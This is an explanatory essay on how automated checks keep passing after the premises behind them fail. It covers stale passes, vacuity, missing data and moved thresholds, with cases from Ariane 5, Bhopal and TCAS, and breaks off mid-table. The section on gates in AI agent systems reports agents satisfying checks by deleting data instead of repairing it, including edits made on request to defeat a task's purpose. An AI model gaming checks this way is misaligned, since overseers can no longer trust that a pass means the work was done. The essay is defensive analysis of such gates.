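# Monitoring the premises behind automated rules

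## What a rule assumes about the world

An automated rule is a condition that a machine evaluates to decide whether to allow, block or approve something. A bank's computer declines card payments above a certain amount; an office door unlocks for anyone who types a valid password; a software company's server accepts a change to a program if the program still passes its tests. Each evaluation is called a check, and it returns a verdict, usually pass or fail. People adopt a rule for a purpose, which is a state of affairs they want, such as less fraud or a building free of intruders.

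The machine can seldom observe directly whether a rule's purpose is achieved. The lock compares typed characters with stored ones, which keeps intruders out only if, for instance, staff keep their passwords to themselves. That condition is one of the rule's premises, the statements about the world that must be true for compliance with the rule to achieve its purpose. A premise can become false while the rule stays the same, and the machine then keeps returning passes that no longer show that the purpose is achieved. Premise monitoring is the practice of watching for premises that become false.

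Consider an invented software team with an auto-merge rule. If a change to the code is under 50 lines long and passes all the tests, it merges (becomes part of the shared program) without human review. Longer changes go to a reviewer. The team wants to save its reviewers' time while letting no more than one defect a week escape into the product. When it adopts the rule, its programmers submit 100 small changes a week, 4% of them are defective, and the tests miss 10% of the defective ones:

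100 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4 escaped defects a week

That is one every two and a half weeks, well within what the team will tolerate. The server needs only a line count and a set of test results to apply the rule. The whole case for adopting the rule depends on the number of changes a week, the share that are defective and the share of defects that the tests miss, but none of these appear in the rule.

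### Premises, compliance and purpose

The team's reasoning has a simple form:

premises + compliance ⇒ purpose

The auto-merge rule assumes that the product of the three figures stays at or below one. If it does, and every merged change complies with the rule, the team gets what it wants.

The scheme comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with working out what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood several basic issues, including control and what it means to refine a requirement. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the paper, defines a requirement (R) as what the customer wants from the project. Domain knowledge (D) describes the environment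 as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification (S) is a property that engineers can implement directly and that supports the requirement. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) writes the relation between them as D, S ⊨ R, which means that R is true in every situation where D and S are both true. In the scheme above, D is the premises, S is compliance with the rule, and R is the purpose. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, calls such an entailment a satisfaction argument and adds that the statements in D and S must all be consistent with one another, since contradictory statements entail anything, including the purpose.

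The zoo turnstile in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) shows why a rule needs premises about the world. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The computer that controls the turnstile receives one signal when someone inserts a coin and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It receives no signal when a visitor walks in. Any rule for the computer must therefore concern coins, pushes and locks, and it can guarantee the requirement only if two things are true of the turnstile: nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. Observation could refute either premise. If a visitor climbs over the barrier, the zoo loses a payment even though the coin count and lock signals are normal.

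A pass therefore establishes only compliance. Since the premises and compliance together imply the purpose, a pass lets us conclude only that the purpose holds if the premises do. Formal proof does not remove this condition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper about commitments that bind AI agents, repeats an observation from a 1985 work by Smith that a proof relates a system to a model of that system, but does not relate the model to the world. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, adds that a result proved about an earlier state of a system remains true of that state, but anyone who wants to rely on it for a decision today has to establish today's premises.

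The same rule can therefore be sound in one place and useless in another. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, imagines the password lock moved from an office to a care home for the elderly, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them with each other. The software meets its specification in both buildings, but it keeps unauthorised people out only in the office.

### The stale pass

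A rule can also stay where it is while its surroundings change. Suppose that coding agents now write most of the team's small changes. There are 1,500 a week, 6% are defective, and the tests, which the team wrote with its own programmers' habits in mind, miss 30% of the defective ones:

1,500 × 0.06 × 0.30 = 27 escaped defects a week

This is more than 67 times the original figure. Yet every merged change is under 50 lines and passed all its tests, as the rule requires, so an auditor checking the server's log would find no wrong verdicts. Each of these verdicts is a stale pass, which is a correct "pass" from a rule after one of its premises has become false.

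Of the three figures, volume contributed most to the increase in escaped defects. If only volume had risen, 6 defects a week would escape. If only the tests' miss rate had risen, 1.2 would escape, just over the limit. The rise in the defect rate alone would give 0.6, which the team could still accept, so one of the beliefs behind a rule can turn out wrong without defeating the rule's purpose. An engineer who sampled merged changes one at a time would miss the rise in volume, because volume is not a property of any single change. If the tests let every sound change through, about 0.4% of merged changes were defective at adoption and about 1.9% are now. The engineer would therefore see quality getting four or five times worse, although the number of defects entering the product had risen 67-fold.

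A verdict and the state of a premise can combine in four ways:

| | Premise true | Premise false |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule passes** | Compliance secures the purpose. | The verdict is correct, but it gives no assurance about the purpose. If the premise was once true, this is a stale pass. |
| **Rule fails** | The case does not comply. Bringing it into compliance would secure the purpose. | The case does not comply. Bringing it into compliance would not secure the purpose. |

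The scheme runs in one direction only, so a failed check does not show that the purpose is in danger. A 60-line correction to comments fails the auto-merge rule but would have harmed nobody. In the bottom row, the value of a repair depends on the premise. A programmer whose 60-line change fails can split it into two changes of 30 lines, and both may then pass. The team can accept that while the premise holds, but once it is false, the split only turns a visible fail into two stale passes. The purpose may also still be met for a while by luck when the premise is false, as in a week when the coding agents make few mistakes.

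People often do not know whether a premise holds, so Gopinath sorts premises into established, violated and unknown, and counts a premise as unknown when the evidence for it is missing, out of date, ambiguous or unauthenticated.

### Faults that resemble a stale pass

When a rule fails to serve its purpose, any of several faults may be responsible, and each has a different remedy. The simplest is a violation, in which the machine does not apply the rule's condition. For example, a server bug might let a 400-line change merge without review. Comparing the merged changes with the rule will expose this violation, but it won't reveal stale passes. Another fault is the vacuous pass, which a machine returns when the situation the rule governs never arose or was never examined, so there is no evidence of compliance. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate with this fault.

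Some rules were wrong from the start. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to set off. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the brake may release when the driver doesn't want to set off. He suggests that a similar mistake may lie behind an incident at Warsaw airport, where an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. The braking logic appears to have relied on the wheels turning if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane aquaplanes. Better analysis at the design stage could have found the error in both cases. The auto-merge team's premise was true at adoption, so no analysis at that point would have found it false.

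Whether a rule went stale or never worked can depend on how its premise is worded. Dhivya Balasubramanian, writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, uses the term "intent drift" for the gap that opens between a security control and the reasons for it. Her example is a 2022 break-in at Uber. An attacker with a contractor's stolen credentials sent the contractor login prompts until the contractor, worn down, approved one. The control worked as designed, and in her account the assumption behind it had been reasonable until attackers learned to exploit fatigue. If the premise was "attackers do not send prompts in bulk", her account is right and the approval led to a stale pass. If it was "people refuse prompts they did not ask for", the premise may never have been true, and attackers only discovered this later. The first wording is more useful to a security team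 because it names a condition that can change and that someone could monitor.

Enforcing a superseded rule is a deployment problem. Suppose the auto-merge team lowers its limit from 50 lines to 20, but one server keeps the old configuration and merges a change of 35 lines. People have already noticed that the old rule no longer suits them and have written a new one, but the server hasn't received it. Switching rules can be hard when a verdict depends on past events. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) examines when a program that has been checking a sequence of events against one policy can continue under another, using only the information it has stored. A stale pass is different because nobody has yet seen the need for a newer rule, so there is none to install.

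### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, because its engineers had reused equipment designed for the flight path of the older Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movements. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one as a backup, with practically the same design and software as on Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier rockets, this let the launch team resume a countdown halted in its last seconds without a new alignment, which would have taken 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept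 it for commonality with Ariane 4.

During those 40 seconds the software calculated a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The largest value this format can hold is 32,767, and converting a larger one causes an error. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal one, because the computer had a workload target of 80% and they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4 the horizontal variable stayed within its limit because the early flight path kept the velocity low enough, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

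About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, the value passed the limit in the backup unit, which shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket disintegrated at 39 seconds.

The rule here was a specification, and people as well as machines judged compliance with it, so it was not strictly an automated rule, but the same logic applies. The units went through rigorous equipment tests, under environmental conditions more demanding than Ariane 5 required. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test used it. In 1992 the project also dropped a plan to include real units in its simulations of the whole flight, partly because they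 were already considered fully qualified. That qualification was stale, because it did not cover the new trajectory. When investigators later ran the software with the actual trajectory, the failure occurred again.

The earlier successes were partly luck. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that when the designers decided not to protect the variable, nobody fully understood what values it might take after lift-off. The premise was true on Ariane 4, but nobody had properly established it. Later engineers could not easily discover it either, because the source code did not mention the reasons for the decision. The Board wrote that, because there was so much documentation, the assumption, "although agreed, was essentially obscured".

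The same design also assumed that software exceptions came from random hardware faults, which was false on Ariane 4 as well as Ariane 5. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any software exception. This is sensible after a random hardware fault, because the backup will almost certainly be healthy. But both units ran identical software on the same flight, so a design error in one was bound to affect the other. The Board asked for a review of all flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies, and recommended that engineers give the documents justifying the code the same attention as the code.

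## How a check keeps passing after its premise fails

A rule's verdict depends only on its inputs, so if the world changes without changing those inputs, the verdict stays the same however often the check runs. The auto-merge rule became outdated in this way because the weekly volume of changes is not one of its inputs. A check can also keep passing because the situation it governs no longer occurs, because it counts missing results as an absence of violations, or because someone has moved its threshold.

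### The premise is not among the inputs

Sometimes a rule relies on a value that is supposed to track its premise, but the value stops being accurate. Jeon gives an example from vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models. It has a cache with 8,192 slots and a counter of how many are free. The program checks the counter before it accepts a new input, on the premise that the counter matches the cache. Because of a bug, the program added 1,500 to the counter at every step for a release that freed nothing. In a six-step test, the counter rose from 8,192 to 15,692, and the check approved an input of 8,193 slots, one more than the cache could hold. An engineer who compared the counter with the cache's capacity after the first step would have found nothing wrong, since the two were still equal.

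Several checks can miss the same premise. In another of Jeon's cases, a project's code declared a database table with three columns and supplied 30 rows of data for it, but the live table had eight columns and 240 rows. The setup script checked only whether the table existed, then printed that it was ready. The next script checked only whether the table was empty, and skipped loading the data because it wasn't. The program that used the table read only two columns, which both versions had. Nobody had recorded who added the other columns or why, so Jeon could not tell which version was right. Two queries to the live table would have revealed the mismatch.

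A test may have the premise built into it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper about the software that supervises AI agents, describes a launcher that installed a package into whichever copy of Python it found on the user's machine. Many operating systems refuse such installs. The launcher's test used a stand-in for Python that accepted every install, so it passed although the launcher did not work on those systems. When the developers rewrote the test to check where the launcher looks for Python and where it installs, five of the seven new cases failed on the old launcher, while the original test still passed. A stand-in reflects what its author believed about the outside world when writing it, so a test that relies on one will also keep passing if an operating system later changes its policy.

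In each of these examples, the premise could become false without changing any input to the check. When that can happen, running the check more often won't reveal the problem, so someone has to observe the premise separately.

### The governed situation no longer occurs

Suppose the auto-merge team also runs a weekly audit, which passes if a reviewer approved every change of 50 lines or more before it merged. The coding agents then begin to split all their work into changes of under 50 lines. The audit still passes, because there are no longer any long changes that could lack approval. People now review none of the work, but the team may take the pass as evidence that they are still reviewing the riskiest changes.

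Researchers know this problem as vacuity, and have studied it most closely in model checking, where a program examines every possible execution of a mathematical model of a system to find out whether the model satisfies a formula. Their usual example is the requirement that every request is eventually granted:

G(request → F grant)

In the formula G(request → F grant), G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "if … then". An if–then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In a system that never makes a request, the first part is never true, so the formula holds even if the system cannot grant anything.

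The standard way to detect vacuity is to alter part of the formula and check again. The engineer replaces one part with whichever of "true" and "false" makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy. If the model still satisfies the altered formula, the part that the engineer replaced made no difference to the original pass. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, work through both replacements for a formula of this kind:

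- Replacing "grant" with "false" gives G(request → F false). Since "false" never becomes true, this can hold only if there are no requests, so it simplifies to G(¬request), or "no request is ever made".
- Replacing "request" with "true" gives G(F grant), or "however long the system has run, another grant is still to come".

The same method works on the audit. Replacing "a reviewer approved it" with "false" turns the audit's condition into "no change of 50 lines or more merged this week". The server's log satisfies that too, so the audit's pass was vacuous.

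Vacuous passes appear to be common in new work. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, quote their claim that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% figure summarizes the laboratory's experience with first runs, when mistakes are most likely, and does not measure how many rules become vacuous after years of use.

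Later researchers disagreed that a vacuous pass always indicates a problem. Ben-David and Kupferman repeat an example about a traffic light that must eventually turn green whenever a car approaches. Many lights turn green in rotation whether or not a car is waiting, so they satisfy the stronger formula "green always comes round again". A vacuity detector therefore reports a problem even though cars arrive and get their green light. If many reports are like this, designers start to ignore all of them.

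Ben-David and Kupferman propose ranking the reports by how likely the altered formula is to hold by chance. They imagine a random execution in which each basic statement, such as "there is a request", is true at any given moment with probability 1/2. The probability of seeing no request in n moments is then (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The probability that grants keep coming is 1. Because a random execution would almost never go without a request, a designer with time for only one report should read the one saying that the system never makes a request.

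Model checking covers all the executions of a model, but a test suite or a weekly audit covers only some of a system's executions. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman therefore call a pass strongly vacuous if part of the specification makes no difference in any execution of the system, and weakly vacuous if it makes no difference in the executions that the tests produced. Weak vacuity may only mean that more tests are needed. If the auto-merge team has no long changes one week by chance, the audit's pass is weakly vacuous. If the team has configured its agents never to submit 50 lines or more, and nobody else writes code, the pass is strongly vacuous and the audit cannot fail.

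Ball and Kupferman also extend the idea to checks written as ordinary code. They count a pass as vacuous if the tests never run some branch of the checking procedure. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos look for vacuity in recorded signals from a system under test, so they don't need a complete model.

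Some formulas would pass on any system. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise the requirement that a vehicle's speed goes over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One respondent's formula meant "at some time in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, it stays above 100 for 20 seconds". If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in those 30 seconds, the "if" condition is false at that moment and the formula holds, so a parked car would pass. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it stays above 100 for the first 20, so the formula also holds. Joining the two conditions with "and" instead of "if" would have expressed the requirement.

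Vacuity detection does not, however, find the main fault in the auto-merge team's process. The server receives 1,500 small changes a week and tests them. Of these, 90 are defective, and the tests reject 63. A vacuity detector would not flag the rule, because the rule applies to a common situation and often blocks a change. The 27 defects that escape would therefore go unreported.

### Missing data counted as "no violation"

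Jeon's release gate gave vacuous passes although there was plenty for it to examine. The gate decided whether a new version of a monitoring system could go out by running the system's detectors, which look for particular conditions in stored sensor readings, on cases with known answers. On the recorded run, one of the databases was not ready, so every case that needed it ended in an error and the gate marked those cases "unavailable". The part of the gate that tested whether a detector stayed silent when it should ran neither of its two cases, and the part that tested for inconsistencies ran six of its eight. The gate still returned a pass. It took only 48 seconds because much of the work had not happened, and the gate went on passing for about two weeks.

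The gate's first decision rule collected the cases that had produced a result and counted the violations among them. If R is the set of cases with a result, the rule was:

pass if the number of violations in R = 0

When no case produces a result, R is empty, so the violation count is zero and the gate passes, whatever the detectors would have done. A second rule combined the available results into one answer and failed the release only if that answer was "false". With no results, the answer was a special value meaning "no answer", so the gate would pass in this case too.

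The auto-merge rule can go wrong in the same way. It requires a change to pass all the tests. If a fault prevents the server from loading any tests, no test fails, and the server will merge every short change it receives unless it also confirms that the tests ran.

No single component of Jeon's gate was obviously broken. The script that prepared the database caught the error and printed a warning, which is reasonable for a setup script. Marking a case "unavailable" was accurate. But before counting violations, the gate removed the cases that would have revealed the problem, and it never compared the number of cases left with the number there should have been.

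The repair added this comparison and a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a fail does. The table shows the results of applying the old and new rules to the two parts of the recorded run and, for contrast, to two invented runs with nothing missing.

| Cases expected | Cases run | Violations found | Old verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine |
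| 8 | 6 | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | Fail | Fail |

The gate blocked the next release on the same result, six cases out of eight, that it had been passing for two weeks. It calculates the expected number from the case definitions. A number typed in by hand would have depended on a new premise, that nobody had added a case since, and that premise could also go stale. An expected count would also expose an AI-written check that never returns a verdict. Jeon recommends testing every such gate with an input on which nothing runs, because an input on which everything works will never reveal the fault.

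A third verdict, "could not run", helps only if people count it in their statistics. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a set of gates on 233 deliberately altered files to see how often they passed bad work. In 84 cases a gate reported that it could not run, and the researchers' software left these cases out of the error rate, which then looked perfect. In fact the gates could run, and they should have rejected these files because they were empty or malformed.

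After Jeon's repair, the new count showed that a case had run, but the gate still did not require each detector to find what it was supposed to find. Separate work on the same system identified a detector that was firing by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. If the reading had shifted by slightly more than that, the detector would have stopped firing, but every case would still have run and the gate would have passed.

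The release gate is one of nine cases in Jeon's study, which don't show how common such faults are. Jeon found the two cases from public projects while looking for this pattern, and kept no record of how many other projects were sound. The study is better evidence that the fault is easy to overlook. While writing it, Jeon found the same defect in a tool built to keep confidential terms out of the paper's files. If the tool skipped the only file it was given, it found zero violations and reported a pass.

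### The threshold is moved

An alarm threshold usually depends on an assumption about what is normal. In 1984, water got into a storage tank at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and started a runaway reaction that released methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic chemical. IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and mentions unofficial estimates of more than 16,000. The plant's operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the MIC at a safe temperature. According to Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, the company had ordered the plant, which was losing money, to cut costs. The plant turned the refrigeration off, most likely to save money, and raised the high-temperature alarm's threshold to match. This removed any chance of an early warning that the temperature was rising.

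The original threshold made sense because the MIC was supposed to be cold, so a warm reading meant something was wrong. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a page on a campaign site, quotes an investigation report that put the MIC at 15–20 °C before the accident, against a requirement of about 0 °C. At that temperature, an alarm set for cold storage would have sounded continuously, and correctly. The plant could have stopped it by turning the refrigeration back on, but raised the threshold instead, which left the MIC warm. According to the same report, a lower temperature would have slowed the reaction and allowed considerably more time to act. The new threshold also meant that the alarm could go off only after some of the remaining time had passed.

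Accounts of the alarm differ. According to IChemE's database, the plant disconnected it when the refrigeration went out of service. According to material from Purdue University, the set point stayed at 11 °C while the tank was at 15–20 °C. If so, the reading was above the limit before the reaction began. Either way, the alarm could not have distinguished a tank that was merely warm from one in which a reaction was starting.

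Moving a threshold is sometimes the right decision. Suppose the auto-merge team has an alarm that sounds when more than one defect escapes in a week, and it now sounds every week because 27 escape. If the team raises the limit to 30 because the noise is annoying, it has done what Leveson describes at Bhopal. But if it raises the limit because the product has become an internal prototype for which 30 defects a week are harmless, the new limit fits the team's new purpose. The alarm's log will look the same in both cases, so an auditor can tell them apart only if the team recorded why it changed the limit.

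Toolmakers face similar pressure. Ben-David and Kupferman report that designers complained so much about vacuity warnings that some tools now report only particular kinds, to avoid annoying users. This may be sensible when most warnings are like the one about the traffic light, but a clean report now covers fewer kinds of vacuity than it used to.

A warning is also not enough if nobody acts on it. Leveson, who proposes deriving warning signs from the assumptions behind a system's design, points out that an audit at Bhopal two years before the accident found many of the alarms and other safety devices inoperable or inadequate. Union Carbide did not follow up to make sure the plant corrected these problems.

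### Hand-written gates in AI agent systems

In many AI agent systems, the agent attempts a task, a gate checks the result, and the agent tries again if the gate rejects it. The gate is often a short program that someone wrote for that one task, so there is no formula to alter. Jeon identifies three things that vacuity detection in model checking relies on: a claim stated separately from the code that evaluates it, a set of cases that can be re-examined under a modified claim, and a record of which values the verdict used. The release gate had none of these, and a typical hand-written gate is unlikely to have them either.

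A check can also keep passing after its premise fails if the work changes while the check stays the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate vacuous if it passes when the work it should examine is missing or empty. One of their gates, which checked the repair of a financial ledger, required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because debits and credits are both zero and no transaction lacks a category. An agent could therefore pass by deleting every row. The agent's instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions.

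A gate's own search can also leave it with nothing to check. Another of their gates was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched for citations using a pattern built from a list of known law reports, then checked the matches against the same list. A citation to a law report not on the list never matched, so the gate never examined it. When the researchers gave it a document containing an invented case, it found no citations to check and passed the document.

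Bhardwaj and colleagues examined gates from their own published catalogue of 69 agent tasks and found 47 defects, all in code that had already passed review. They attribute all 47 to vacuity, but their breakdown lists three kinds of defect: 34 gates accepted bad work, 11 reported a rejection as an inability to run, and 2 rejected good work. The figure describes one group's gates, so it is not an estimate for agent systems in general.

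After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 171 damaged files. But those files had been emptied or had their contents completely replaced, the same kinds of damage the researchers had used when repairing the gates. The researchers then tested the unchanged gates with subtler damage, keeping each file's structure but removing its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 files, or 23%. One gate accepted a privacy policy that had all the required headings with nothing under them. A test with an empty file would have missed this, because an empty file has no headings and the gate correctly rejects it.

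Removing content produces false alarms as well. The researchers first counted 21 bad acceptances among 67 files, then discarded seven files because the gates had correctly accepted them. One task, for instance, required that no test contain a fixed delay. An emptied file has no delays, so it meets the requirement. As with the traffic light, someone has to know a rule's purpose to tell whether an empty pass is a fault.

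The usual fix is to make the gate confirm that the work exists before checking it. The ledger gate now has a list of the original transactions and rejects the ledger if any are missing. For other tasks, the gate's author must set a minimum amount of work, and a minimum that is too high will block legitimate results. Such fixes matter more when an AI agent does the work, since deletion is often the easiest way to satisfy a gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked five AI agents, which were not shown the gate, to write edits that technically met a task's requirement but defeated its purpose. The edits exposed 16 defects, and in three unrelated tasks an agent deleted the offending item instead of repairing it.

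Searching the source code for vacuous checks is harder than it seems. The researchers scanned their own 2,811 test functions and found 14 that would pass on an empty collection. Three of these were security tests, such as one checking that no tool accepts a file path, and they still passed when the researchers disabled every tool. The first version of the scanner looked for tests that examine items one by one, so it missed tests that gather the bad items into a list and check that the list is empty. Those tests pass on an empty collection for the same reason.

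Neither the scanner nor the damaged files would have caught the fault in the launcher's test, because nothing in the test was missing. The test ran, and its stand-in for Python returned a definite result. That result did not match the behavior of real operating systems, and the only way to discover this was to try an install on one.

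## Finding premises and tracing what depends on them

A team can monitor a premise only after someone has thought of it. For example, a developer would try the launcher on a real operating system only after wondering whether the test's stand-in for Python was accurate. One method for finding premises comes from military planning and another from accident prevention. Once a team has listed its premises, it also needs to know which rules and approvals depend on each one, because several decisions made by different people may depend on the same false belief.

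### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed the first method while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extrapolating from current trends, which works badly when the trends break, as they did at the end of the Cold War. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start from an existing plan, identify the assumptions behind it, and ask which of them could fail within the period the plan covers. For each assumption that could fail, they choose signposts (events or thresholds that show the assumption weakening), shaping actions that help keep it true, and hedging actions that prepare for its failure.

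Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the terms with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes warm weather, and a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Booking the table is a shaping action, and asking in advance to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

Most assumptions need no such attention. In the RAND report, an assumption is important only if negating it would significantly change the plan. The book calls the assumptions on which a plan's success most heavily depends "load-bearing". The researchers and the doctrine writers agreed on 23 assumptions in a draft of future Army doctrine, and 8 of these were implicit. One was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. This assumption was unimportant by the report's test, because the Army would operate the same way if it fought alone. Another was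 that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine would have serious problems if they were not.

To find implicit assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look for choices in the plan and ask what would have to be true for each choice to be a good one. The auto-merge rule's 50-line limit is one such choice. Length matters only if short changes are safer or if their defects are easier for the tests to catch. The requirement to pass the tests suggests another premise, which the team may never have discussed, that nobody weakens a test in the same change the test is supposed to check. If this premise is false, a pass is worthless, so the premise is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable, because a short change can easily include an edit to a test.

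People who know a plan well are useful for finding its assumptions but less useful for imagining how those assumptions might fail. For the Army work, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to guess the Army's role. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Because the experts knew nothing of the intervening events, they could not simply extend current trends. The researchers took possible changes from the questions, such as the United Nations having enough military strength to enforce sanctions, and compared them with the list of assumptions. They had no systematic procedure for this and relied on discussion.

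A good signpost is clear and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues repeat an example from Peter Schwartz's book about planning at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, on the assumption that gas prices would hold. European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35% of their oil and gas markets open to the Soviet Union, and a political thaw could end that agreement and bring in cheap gas. Shell's planners therefore identified politicians and economists who might lead a Soviet reform, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The example does not include how many other signposts Shell watched that proved useless. Some changes also lack a clear signpost. An Army workshop could find no single event that would show whether the United Nations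 had replaced the United States as the world's policeman.

### Assumption-based leading indicators

Leveson adapted some of RAND's ideas to accident prevention. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption behind a system's safety has failed or become dangerously weak, and she derives indicators from the design of the particular system. Industries had spent decades looking for general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, with little progress. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the Space Shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia, and none helped predict the loss.

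Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. One line of the analysis runs as follows:

1. The engineers list the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that TCAS contributes to a pilot losing control of the aircraft.
2. They turn the hazard into a constraint. TCAS must not disrupt the pilots during critical phases of flight.
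3. They look for ways in which the constraint could break. TCAS might distract the pilots with an instruction during take-off.
4. They add a control. Pilots can switch to a mode that displays nearby aircraft but gives no instructions.
5. They write down what the control assumes. Pilots will use this mode only during take-off or on the final approach to parallel runways.
6. They decide whether the assumption could plausibly fail. If so, they specify an indicator by stating the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it is false.

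The fifth step is easy to leave out because the fourth appears to have solved the problem. But a pilot who leaves the quiet mode on for a whole flight no longer receives the instructions that prevent collisions. The control therefore adds a premise about pilots' habits, which can be confirmed only by observing pilots in service.

Other TCAS assumptions are numerical. The designers required TCAS to work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on this figure, so Leveson wants someone to monitor traffic density and recompute the safety parameters if it changes.

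Writing an assumption down does not ensure that anyone checks it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots received conflicting instructions from TCAS and a Swiss air traffic controller. According to Leveson, the system's safety assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would follow TCAS in a conflict, and that airlines would train them to do so. The control centre had been working at night without the second controller for a while. The airline had not trained its pilots as assumed for a long time, and apparently either nobody was responsible for checking the training or whoever was had not done so. Nobody had ever checked whether pilots followed TCAS in such conflicts. Each of these assumptions was simple enough to monitor, and at least two had failed well before the collision.

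There is little evidence that the method prevents accidents. Dokas and colleagues applied a related procedure to a drinking-water treatment plant and found 43 warning signs, 37 of which the plant was not already using. The plant's managers and staff thought 14 of the 43 important enough to add to their safety system. Their judgement is a good sign that the procedure is useful, but the result does not include a comparison of accident rates. Leveson calls her own experience of documenting TCAS's assumptions anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluation.

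### Whether to choose premises by likelihood

Nobody can monitor every premise, but Leveson argues against dropping those that seem unlikely to fail, because estimates of likelihood usually leave out what is hard to quantify, such as operators' mistakes, poor management decisions and software faults. Boeing assumed that its 787 would have one battery failure in 10 million flight hours. Two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

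She also objects that, in a common form of hazard analysis, engineers estimate how likely a hazard is before they have worked out what could cause it. If the estimate is low, they may do no further analysis, so they never discover the causes that would have changed their minds. People also tend to judge an event improbable when they can't easily think of a way for it to happen. She therefore asks only whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, she keeps it under consideration and prioritizes it by the severity of the consequences.

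This still leaves some role for likelihood. Leveson accepts plausibility as a substitute for it, and she allows engineers to treat a meteorite striking an aircraft as practically impossible, although it could happen. She avoids the false precision of a number, which often leads people to dismiss a possibility permanently.

Dewar and colleagues are more willing to use probability. If a list gets too long, they would drop the items with the lowest risk, roughly importance multiplied by the probability of failure. But they advise planners to resist doing so for as long as possible, and their example supports Leveson. The Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. The disappearance of the Soviet threat would have seemed one of the less plausible ways for that to change, so a planner trimming the list by probability might have crossed it off.

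The auto-merge team would have faced the same difficulty. Before coding agents were common, its programmers might have put the chance of a fifteenfold rise in volume close to zero. But if someone had asked them whether anything prevented such a rise, they would have had to say no. Counting changes takes almost no effort, so they had little reason to estimate the probability. There is more reason to consider likelihood when a check takes a lot of work, such as having an engineer examine hundreds of merged changes by hand.

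### The premise record

Leveson's indicators state an assumption, how and when to check it, and the action to take. A usable premise record needs a little more, because the person who reads it may not have been present when the team adopted the rule. Here is one for the volume of changes in the auto-merge example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Statement** | People and coding agents together submit no more than 135 changes of under 50 lines a week. |
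| **Dependent rules** | The auto-merge rule |
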